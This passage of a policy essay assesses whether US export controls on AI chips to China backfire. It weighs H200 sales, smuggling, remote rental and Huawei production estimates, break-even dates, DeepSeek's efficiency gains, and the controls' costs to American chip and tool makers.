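In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip. Sacks had hoped that sales would prevent China from becoming independent in semiconductors, but within days he said that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted that independence. The US government began reviewing licence applications case by case in January and eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

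For months, almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China. In *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, Li (2026) reported in mid-July that more companies had licences but deliveries were still negligible. H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 26. Nvidia said that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s that its licences covered.

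Beijing loosened its limits a little in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese officials were approving imports case by case. Each buyer's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Washington still had a presumption of denial for licences to send H200s to Chinese companies' sites outside China. Hong Kong was almost the only place acceptable to both governments, but it doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

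Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended October 25. On November 17, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by then, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

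The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In October a Chinese university's procurement notice listed H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000. Even at a third of that price, 600,000 chips would be worth about $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales.

Chinese companies still seemed to want the H200. By late October, a mainland quote for a server with eight of them was about three times as high as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The quote doesn't show that anyone bought at that price, and the worldwide memory shortage may have helped raise it, but it suggests that Beijing's limits kept out chips that companies would have bought.

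Orders for Chinese chips don't appear to have fallen, though nobody seems to have published conclusive figures. In September Huawei said it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. A few tens of thousands of H200s could hardly have changed that, when Huawei alone was on course to make more than a million chips in 2026. The permissions never led to large sales, so they didn't test whether such sales would take customers from Huawei.

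Washington could not restart those sales simply by allowing them. But it tried only after seven years of restrictions had led Beijing to distrust American suppliers and had helped create Chinese alternatives worth protecting, so we can learn little from this about what would have happened if Washington had never interrupted sales. Before the countrywide controls, Chinese AI companies overwhelmingly bought American chips, even though Huawei had sold AI chips since 2019. If sales had continued, Huawei would probably have had fewer customers for its AI chips in the early 2020s. How long that would have lasted depends on when Beijing would have intervened even without the controls.

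### Whether Beijing would protect Huawei anyway

Just Security argues that selling American chips to China would do little to weaken its efforts to build its own, because Beijing has a well-funded plan to replace foreign ones. The article compares an AI chip to a generator. The maker doesn't control what the customer powers with it, and the customer can replace it later. Sales would therefore speed up China's AI while its chip industry continued to grow. McGuire told The Wire China that Huawei's chips are "nowhere near as good" as Nvidia's and that the company can't make nearly enough of them, so Washington has little reason to sell China better ones to hold back its chipmakers.

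The events of 2025 and 2026 mostly support them. Beijing blocked the H20 when Chinese companies were ready to buy it, then let in only small numbers of H200s. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in November 2026 that some American policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

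Beijing can also choose how many chips to let in. In the example where buyers want 100 chips and Chinese chipmakers can make 30, it could admit 70 American ones. Its AI companies would then have all the chips they wanted, and its chipmakers would still sell everything they could make. So far Beijing has been much more restrictive, which suggests that it is willing to hold back its AI companies to help its chipmakers, or that it doesn't want the AI companies to get used to the H200.

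The best answer to these critics is that when Beijing turns away H200s to protect Huawei, Chinese AI companies have less computing power, because Huawei can't currently fill the gap. The better the American offer, the more China gives up by refusing it. Beijing did give way slightly in August. If it keeps refusing, the chips never reach Chinese data centres and Washington has lost little by offering them. If it accepts, Nvidia gets at least some of the revenue and users that might have gone to Huawei. But by this reasoning, Washington should want Beijing to refuse if the American aim is to slow China's AI, and to accept if the aim is to keep China dependent.

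The case that the controls backfired is also weaker if Beijing would have protected its chipmakers anyway, because then the American ban didn't give Huawei its protected market. Critics of the controls can reply that Beijing let its companies buy Nvidia's chips freely until Washington began to restrict them, so its protection of Huawei is partly a response to the controls. But Beijing protected its battery makers without such provocation, and it may have waited longer with AI chips only because the Chinese ones were not yet good enough.

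Just Security suggests renting China computing power, or selling it access to AI models, instead of selling it chips. Washington could stop either service at any time, which it can't do with a chip already in Shanghai. But the risk of a cutoff would make Chinese customers want to leave, and the November 2026 rule now restricts large-scale renting.

### Selling chips slightly better than China's own

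The "sliding scale" would keep the chips that Nvidia may sell China slightly ahead of Huawei's. Suppose Huawei's best chip scores 60 on some performance scale and Nvidia's best scores 300. Nvidia could sell China a chip that scores 70, and once Huawei reached 90, it could sell one that scores 100. Chinese companies would always have a reason to prefer Nvidia's chips but would never get its best ones. Rhodium Group thinks the Trump administration would keep the controls on chipmaking tools under such a scheme, because the administration wants Huawei to improve slowly.

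A small advantage may not keep customers, however. In Saari's equation, if the extra performance is worth only 5 and switching costs 10, a company leaves once it rates the danger of depending on Nvidia above 15. If Huawei's software improves until switching costs only 2, the threshold drops to 7. Washington could raise the threshold again by allowing sales of much better chips, but that would strengthen the Chinese AI companies it wants to slow.

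The scale also gives Beijing a reason to support Huawei. Rhodium Group points out that if Washington relaxes its limits whenever Chinese chips improve, each improvement also lets China buy better American chips. Under a fixed limit, Beijing gains only the better Chinese chips.

Washington would also need to know how many chips Huawei can make, because a Chinese chip that matches the limit isn't an alternative for most buyers if Huawei can supply only a third of them. Raising the limit because of one good design would then mostly add to China's supply of chips and have little effect on Huawei's sales. In March 2026 Huawei introduced the 950PR, which Heim says still falls short of the H200, a chip Nvidia launched in 2023, because the 950PR's memory is slower. By that measure, the H200 is slightly better than what Huawei sells, so it is close to what a sliding scale would have allowed in 2026.

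## Whether China ends up with less AI computing power, and for how long

Chinese AI companies can use chips bought legally abroad, smuggled chips, chips rented in foreign data centres, and chips made in China. The American controls reduce legal purchases, push companies towards smuggling and renting, and may increase Chinese production. On this measure, the controls backfire if they add more computing power through Chinese production than they keep out from abroad.

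### The account for 2026

The four sources are added together here in units of the H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the H200 has the same processor with better memory, so an H200 counts as one H100. A B300, Nvidia's flagship of 2025, counts as about two and a half. These conversions ignore memory, which matters a lot for running finished models.

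Legal purchases are the smallest item. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October probably made up most of the year's total. At $20,000 to $30,000 a chip, those sales would amount to about 100,000 H200s, many of which may still be in Hong Kong.

Smuggling is much larger and much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put the number of smuggled chips in the tens of thousands. More recently, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They work with SemiAnalysis, which compares the number of chips leaving the supply chain with the number found in known data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus data centre needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips.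 At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million chips of that generation.

That million presumably built up over several years. For 2026 alone, Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion worth in public trade statistics. They note that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. If each holds eight AI chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. If those were all B300s, they would have the computing power of 550,000 H100s. Some of the trade may be legal, because the customs category also covers ordinary servers. But Nanos and colleagues think an even larger flow comes through the United States. A plausible range for 2026 is the equivalent of 200,000 to 1 million H100s.

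Another of their figures is weaker evidence than it looks. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. But China classifies servers by where they were made and Taiwan by where they were first sent, so a legal server that travelled through Malaysia would also add to the mismatch.

Chinese companies rented foreign computing power equal to about a million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews's *China Bypasses US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026), a Russian article that relays a South China Morning Post report. The article also gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure may include capacity that companies were already renting in 2025, so they could have added less than a million that year.

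This renting was legal. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that American officials had begun mapping it after the release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The forecast for 2027 now looks too high because it predates the November rule on remote access. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put loans for related data centres on hold. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies could still build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

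Estimates of Chinese production vary the most. Huawei will probably make one to two million AI chips in 2026. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, so those chips would be equal to 0.6 to 1.2 million H100s. In Senate testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited a much lower estimate by the Institute for Progress, equal to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. An estimate from the Center for a New American Security, reported by TIME, implies that all Chinese manufacturers together would make fewer than 445,000 chips.

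At the other end, the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines will "almost certainly" be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026. But the shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many of those dies end up in finished chips, so the 1.2 million is a generous upper figure.

It is harder to estimate what China would have had without controls. McGuire notes that Nvidia used to get 20 to 25 percent of its revenue from China. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American output in 2026 will be 6.89 million B300s, equivalent to about 17 million H100s. China's share at 20 percent would be equivalent to 3.4 million H100s. McGuire's figures imply a higher total, the equivalent of 33 million H200s from Nvidia alone, probably because he rates the newest chips more highly. China's share of that at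 25 percent would be equivalent to 8.3 million H200s.

| Source, in millions of H100s | With the controls | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bought abroad legally | 0.1 | 3.4–8.3 |
| Smuggled | 0.2–1.0 | 0 |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 0 |
| Made in China | 0.15–1.2 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5–3.3 | 3.4–8.3 |

The zeros in the last column favour the critics, because without controls Huawei would surely have made some AI chips and Chinese companies would have rented some capacity abroad. Even so, the totals are close only if every uncertain item takes the value most favourable to the critics. So even if the controls were responsible for every AI chip made in China, they would probably still have left China with less computing power in 2026.

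China's limited AI investment is one reason to doubt the upper end of the last column. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that Chinese companies will invest $139 billion in AI in 2026, and estimates that China's build-out is 15 to 20 percent of American investment. Colossus's hardware cost about $35,000 per chip, so $139 billion would buy about four million such chips if all of it went to hardware. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. However, McGuire thinks Chinese companies invest so little mainly because they can't get the chips.

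Beijing's own policy on chip imports is a better reason for doubt. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes reports that Chinese officials told laboratories to run models on Chinese chips, while considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research. If Beijing would have protected Huawei this strictly even without American controls, imports might have been well under 3.4 million, and the controls would have kept out much less than the table suggests.

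### Signs of a shortage

China has plenty of data-centre capacity for more chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts in China, against 56 in the United States. Although these figures cover data centres of every kind, China's capacity is over 40 percent of the American total, while its AI computing power is a far smaller share of America's.

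In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's flagship campus in Inner Mongolia, which has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment. They estimate that the campus has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

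Black-market prices also show a shortage now, though they are weak evidence about the 2030s. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. Nvidia was also requiring partners abroad to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese.

### Forecasts under looser and tighter rules

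When Trump announced H200 sales in December 2025, McGuire estimated the effect of large sales. He assumed Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, about 9 and 3 percent of the computing power Nvidia would produce in those years. He used his deliberately high figures for Huawei, two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. On these assumptions, the three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could produce itself in any year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

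China got about 100,000, far fewer than McGuire forecast. The forecast still illustrates what much looser rules could do, but McGuire assumes that Huawei would make the same number of chips whether or not Nvidia sold any. It therefore can't show whether export controls backfire by leading Huawei to make more.

In a rough comparison of rated processing power, the Huawei chips he assumes for 2026 and 2027 would equal about 3.3 million H200s, against 7.5 million imported. So even if the imports had shut Huawei down completely for those two years, China would have had more than twice as much computing power with them. Any benefit to the United States would have come later, if Huawei had built fewer factories.

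Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on what they count. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if nobody exported or smuggled any American AI chips there. The advantage would fall to less than 4 times if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newest generation of chips. Trump had refused to approve the B30A. Rhodium Group compares all the capacity available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, with everything installed in the United States. It estimates that the United States will have 6 or 7 times as much in 2027 unless Washington enforces the rules much more strictly.

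In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group tests how two policies would change the American lead in AI computing power. Under the looser one, Trump makes a deal with China and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud firms. The lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to either 5 or 3 times by 2030. Under the stricter one, Washington shuts down smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. This doubles the lead in 2027 from 6 to 12 times, and by 2030 it either rises to 17 times or falls to 5. Under both policies, the 2030 result depends on how well China expands its own chip production.

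| American lead in 2030 | Weak Chinese expansion | Strong Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Looser rules | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

In either column, the American lead is clearly larger under strict enforcement. But this comparison assumes that American policy doesn't affect whether China's expansion is weak or strong, and critics of the controls say it does. If they are right that looser rules lead to a weak expansion and strict enforcement provokes a strong one, the cells to compare are the two on the diagonal, and the American lead in 2030 is 5 times in both.

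So even if strict enforcement fully determined how fast Chinese production grew, it would about break even in 2030, after giving the United States a much larger lead in 2027. If it explained only part of that growth, it would still come out ahead in 2030. To backfire by then, it would have to cause Chinese production to expand more than in Rhodium Group's optimistic case. It could still backfire after 2030, because in the optimistic case Chinese production would be growing fast while the American lead shrank.

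Both policies are also versions of the controls, so comparing them doesn't directly show what would happen without controls. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is a muddle between the two.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek better

If a laboratory learns to train an equally good model with half as many calculations, it can train twice as many such models on the same chips. Useful capacity is therefore hardware multiplied by efficiency. Controls that halve a country's hardware would backfire if they led its engineers to make training more than twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

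The Cipher Brief presents DeepSeek as a case of this, writing that its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 "without access to cutting-edge chips". That is misleading. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that R1 and V3, the model it was built on, relied on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia designed that chip to fit under the 2022 limits, and it calculates about as fast as an H100 but has slower links to other chips. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the 2022 limits let powerful chips through, and it is poor evidence of what Chinese engineers could do without them.

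DeepSeek's engineers did have to find clever ways around the slower links. A large model has to be divided among many chips, which constantly exchange results. The engineers reserved part of each chip to manage this traffic, and timed the calculations so that the chips kept working while data was in transit. They would have had less reason to do this with H100s, which have faster links.

Other savings had little to do with the controls. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it processes each piece of text with only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. Western laboratories were already working on both methods because they save any developer money. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which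 would cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier experiments.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". McGuire notes that DeepSeek said again in December 2025 that computing power was its biggest constraint, and Feith cites similar statements by leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. These statements may be self-serving, because the companies want more chips and a shortage is a convenient excuse for trailing American rivals. A company can also dislike a constraint that improves it. Still, the people closest to the work seem to think they would have done better with more hardware.

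Some evidence suggests that the controls changed what Chinese researchers work on. Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards areas such as compressing models and running them more cheaply. They also measured how often developers copied language-model software to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. The difference is small, about one extra copy per project every seven or eight weeks. Other events at the same time, such as the release of popular new models, may explain the change, so the study doesn't establish that the controls caused it.

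Rivals can copy efficiency gains more easily than hardware. DeepSeek published its models and described its methods in detail, so an American laboratory could use the same methods on many more chips. If American laboratories copied every Chinese improvement, the American lead would again depend on hardware alone. But China would still get more out of its chips. Copying therefore helps if the aim is to protect America's lead, but not if the aim is to keep China below some dangerous level of capability.

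AI was getting cheaper everywhere anyway, as Amodei pointed out about DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. The controls may even have reduced Chinese efficiency in some areas, since finding better methods takes many experiments, which require chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

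Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, and the gap may be starting to grow. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, said the best American models were a step ahead but that the gap had narrowed dramatically in 2025. By August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated the two sides at parity in models, but the United States and its allies dominant in chips and cloud computing.

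In November, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that the American lead was growing from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026) also wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Both attribute this to the shortage of chips and to American laboratories' efforts to stop distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

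Chinese models would be further behind if their performance depended only on hardware. According to McGuire, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a country with a sixth of its rival's computing power would need about 15 months to reach the rival's current level. Chinese laboratories have closed part of that gap through more efficient methods and distillation, and they may also devote more of their chips to training. The shortage of chips could have led them to develop the more efficient methods, but distillation works only as long as they have access to American models.

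The lag between the best models also doesn't show how many people can use them. A laboratory can concentrate its chips on one impressive model and then lack the capacity to serve it, as Zhipu did when it had to limit new customers. So Goujon and colleagues can be right that models are at parity even if China is well behind in how much AI work it can do.

### Whether the next few years are decisive

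If an export control reduces China's computing power now but increases it later, whether the control is good or bad depends on when computing power matters most.

Dario Amodei expected "super powerful AI" by 2026 or 2027. Some argue that the next few years are decisive because AI may soon do much of the work of building better AI. If two laboratories have equally good models but one has six times the chips, that laboratory can run six times as many automated researchers and test far more of their ideas. Its next model will probably be better, which improves the researchers in turn, so the lead in hardware produces a growing lead in capability.

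Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened the controls and stopped distillation, and democracies have a commanding lead. In the other, Washington has not done so, or has loosened the rules, and China is close behind. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a stronger view among strategic planners, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would secure a "hundred-year dynasty". There is also a safety argument. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic favours limits on how fast leading laboratories develop AI, but thinks the United States could risk such limits only if China slowed down too.

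Jensen Huang's camp expects slower change. Laboratories have used AI to write code and optimise chips for years, and none has pulled far ahead. If the benefits keep arriving gradually, China's computing power in 2035 matters at least as much as in 2027. Like Nvidia, Anthropic has a financial interest, because it competes with Chinese laboratories. Rhodium Group judges that AI can't yet build its successors without human help, but may be getting close.

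*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025), by the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, argues that if transformative AI is a decade or more away, China may become self-sufficient in chips before it arrives. In that case, the paper argues, the controls would be counterproductive because they would have sped up China's technological independence.

This argument combines the claim that the controls are futile with the claim that they are counterproductive. If AI develops slowly, China will have more time to build its own chip industry, so the controls may have stopped working by the time they matter. That would make them futile. They would be counterproductive only if they caused China to build the industry sooner. Slow progress in AI can't cause that by itself. It only makes the later years matter more, and the controls might backfire in those years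 for other reasons.

### The break-even date

The test from the worked example can be written as an inequality. Call the extra Chinese output that the controls provoke D, and the foreign supply they keep out F. The controls leave China with more computing power in year t if:

D(t) > F(t)

The break-even date is the first year in which this is true. Both sides should be measured in useful capacity, so if scarcity also makes Chinese engineers more efficient, that counts towards D.

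In the account for 2026, F is between 1.3 and 7 million H100s, and D can't exceed China's own production, which is at most 1.2 million. So the date probably hasn't arrived. When it arrives depends on how fast F and D grow. F grows even if the controls block the same number of chips each year, because each new generation is more powerful. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that performance on 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, which is about 60 percent growth a year. In the earlier worked example, blocked imports stayed at 80 units a year, and the controls backfired in year 5 on the yearly measure. If blocked imports had grown by 60 percent a year, the controls would not have backfired until year 11.

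A rough forecast for China starts from the middle of the ranges, with F at 4 million in 2026. Suppose China makes 0.6 million and the controls are responsible for half of that, so D is 0.3 million. If F grows by 60 percent a year and D doubles every year, the break-even date is 2038. If the controls are responsible for all of China's output, it is 2035. If D starts at 0.3 million but triples every year, which would require much faster growth than McGuire expects from Huawei, it is 2031.

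These dates are guesses. The date could come sooner if China makes a breakthrough in EUV lithography, or if Beijing blocks imports regardless of American policy, since the controls would then keep out less. But it is hard to get a date before 2030 from any published estimate.

A government can prefer the controls on this measure without being sure that the next few years are decisive. Suppose the controls cut China's useful capacity by 40 percent until 2030 and raise it by 20 percent afterwards, and that only one period, before or after that date, will matter. If the stakes are the same either way, the controls are worth having as long as the chance that the decisive period comes before 2030 is greater than one in three. If the later gain were 80 percent, that chance would have to be greater than two in three.

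## What the controls cost the United States and its allies

The break-even date compares only China's computing power with and without the controls. If the aim is to preserve America's lead, the effects on American companies also matter. Lost income alone can make the controls too expensive, but they backfire only if they shrink the lead overall, because companies cancel research or customers switch to suppliers that Washington can't influence.

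### From lost sales to a smaller lead

A chip company spends heavily on each new generation before it sells any chips, so it needs a large market to recover the money. ITIF (2023) argues that export controls will leave American companies with less profit to spend on research, while Chinese companies gain the scale to cut prices and invest more. This would make the controls counterproductive only if losing sales in China lowers American companies' total sales, lower sales reduce their research, and the lost research sets the United States back more than the controls set back China.

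There is good evidence that the controls lower sales. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) took every Chinese organisation that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List or two related lists, and used a database of business relationships to find its American suppliers. Across 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 suppliers, share prices fell within 20 days by an average of 2.5 percent relative to what the wider market would have predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion.

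The economists also compared the suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. Relative to those companies, the suppliers' revenue fell 8.6 percent, their workforce fell 6.6 percent, and their operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level. Banks gave them smaller and shorter term loans at higher interest rates. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably for fear that those customers would resell the goods. They did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in allied countries.

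The $130 billion is a loss to shareholders. It reflects investors' estimate of all the future profits the companies would lose, so it is not an annual cost, and it does not measure technology. CEPA, a Washington think tank, nevertheless cited the study as a sign that the controls are "boomeranging". Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending, but they found that capital expenditure did not fall significantly, and took this to mean that the companies' long-term opportunities had not changed much. They also cite a theoretical model in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could leave Americans better off overall.

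The revenue and job losses may be a little overstated, because the economists excluded 17 of the 156 cases, and those were probably milder. Washington sometimes listed the same Chinese customer several times, under different subsidiaries, and the economists kept a case only if the first listing was also the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Including the 17 excluded cases gave similar but noisier results.

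In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher sorted the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index into those that the controls had affected and those that they hadn't, based on what their managers told investors. He compared each group's research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. After Washington listed Huawei in 2019, spending rose by about 30 percent in both groups, and patent filings rose by 21 percent at the affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After the October 2022 rules, research spending rose by 68 percent at the affected companies and 27 percent at the others. Schumacher found no case of managers telling investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

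The controls almost certainly didn't cause that difference. They targeted chips and tools for AI data centres, so the companies they affected also gained most from the AI boom. Schumacher himself offers this explanation, along with government subsidies, continued access to the most demanding customers, and market shares large enough to protect profits. Without the controls, research at the affected companies might have risen by 80 percent instead of 68. He also chose companies that were in the index in September 2024, which would leave out any that had done badly enough to drop out. His study shows that the companies most exposed to the controls had plenty of money for research, but it can't establish that the controls cost nothing.

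The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The New York Fed study covers every industry, and most of its data come from before the countrywide chip controls. A company that makes industrial machinery for one big Chinese customer may have no other buyer, whereas AI chip companies have had more orders than they can fill.

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Hopper sales to China made up about 2 percent of it. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell American data centres the chips it can't sell to China. ITIF (2023) concedes that controls would do less harm to American chipmakers if the controls crippled Chinese chip production, because companies in other countries would then make the products that use advanced chips. It thinks controls on chips don't do this, but controls on the chipmaking tools that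 are hardest to make might.

China matters more to the toolmakers. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the share of worldwide revenue coming from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled from 2022 to 2024 at each toolmaker it examined. Losing those sales would hurt the toolmakers, but they can recover some of the revenue elsewhere. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told investors in July 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on how many wafers the world needs, and that the country where factories process them "doesn't matter". Allen's CSIS report on toolmakers concludes that the controls moved demand for advanced tools to other countries without reducing the total much. But Chinese factories were also stockpiling that year, which may have hidden some of the lost demand. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* found a small effect on chipmakers' revenue and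 a larger one on toolmakers', and predicted that both would grow.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) modelled a much more extreme case, in which American chip companies lost all trade with China at once. They would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, European Union companies $15 billion, Taiwanese companies $14 billion and Japanese companies $12 billion. Mainland Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion, or about 12 percent of what the Americans lost. These estimates weaken the argument that lost American sales mostly finance Chinese rivals. They also weaken the case for the controls, because China would still get its chips if Korean and Taiwanese companies filled its orders.

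A rough calculation suggests that the controls would widen the United States' lead in computing power even if they reduced Nvidia's research. Huang's estimate of $50 billion for China's AI market is about a tenth of what Nvidia could earn in a year at its current pace with that market included. Suppose Nvidia lost all of it, couldn't sell the chips to anyone else, and cut its research by a tenth, and that its chips then improved by 54 percent a year instead of 60. After five years they would be about 17 percent less powerful than they would have been. Even if that left the United States with 17 percent less computing power, the controls would still raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing power as long as they cut China's by more than 17 percent. The midpoints of the ranges in the account for 2026 imply a cut of more than half.

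However, the loss compounds. After 15 years, Nvidia's chips would be 44 percent less powerful than they would have been without the lost research, and by then Chinese factories might have replaced most of what the controls keep out. On these assumptions, the lost research matters little before the 2030s but could matter a lot afterwards.

### Chipmaking tools from Singapore and Malaysia

Ordinary export controls cover only goods that leave the United States, so an American company that makes the same machine in California and Singapore can keep a customer in Shanghai by filling the order from Singapore. When an investor asked about a new rule in 2020, Rick Wallace, the head of the toolmaker KLA, said it would affect "tools that come out of California" and noted that KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore.

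Allen compared the three largest American toolmakers' equipment sales to China with total US exports of such equipment to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. If those three companies accounted for all the exports, the share of their sales to China that shipped from the United States fell from about 63 percent in 2021 to 32 percent in 2024. Foreign-owned companies also export some equipment from American factories, so the true shares were probably slightly lower.

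CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* had warned that the companies could supply China from plants they already had abroad, and industry sources told Allen that much of the shift began as a legal way around the controls. The ratio rose fastest after the rules tightened. KLA and Applied Materials have since committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam Research has built its biggest factory in Malaysia. The companies also had other reasons to expand in Asia, where most of their customers are.

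The United States lost manufacturing jobs when the companies moved production to Singapore. This didn't necessarily narrow the American lead over China, because the companies are still American and the work didn't go to China. But the machines still reached Chinese factories, so for those sales the controls were futile and the United States gave up factory work without any benefit.

Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, reported that the December 2024 rules on chipmaking tools covered equipment made in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, including by American companies. The rules exempted the Netherlands and some other allies, which Washington expected to adopt similar rules. An American toolmaker can therefore no longer avoid these controls by shipping from Singapore, though its factories there are unlikely to move back.

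### Allies that remove American parts

Rules that apply to American technology abroad give foreign companies a reason to stop using it. According to CSET's report, such rules can stop shipments from overseas plants in the short run but encourage companies to remove American technology in the long run.

Foreign equipment makers can sometimes escape American export controls by replacing only some of their American parts. According to SemiAnalysis, the rules normally apply to foreign equipment only if American content makes up more than 25 percent of it. If a Japanese machine sells for $1 million and contains $300,000 of American parts that count towards the limit, the company can escape the rule by buying $60,000 of those parts elsewhere, which lowers the American share to 24 percent. Washington can lower the threshold so that any American content counts, as it has for some equipment. Escaping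 the rule is then much harder, but it also gives the company a reason to replace every American part.

ASML was an early example of the advantage. In a statement quoted by SemiAnalysis, it said that as a European company "with limited US technology in our systems" it could keep shipping everything except EUV machines to China. It did so until the Dutch government imposed its own restrictions. Crosignani and colleagues found that after the United States listed a Chinese company, the company's existing non-US suppliers earned more revenue, and the effect was stronger in US-allied countries. The listed companies also took on more Chinese suppliers.

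When an ally takes over a sale, the United States loses revenue and China still gets the product. If the ally also redesigns the product without American parts, the United States loses the power to block later sales, as happened with satellites. That power is harder to regain than the revenue, because the ally would have to agree to new controls.

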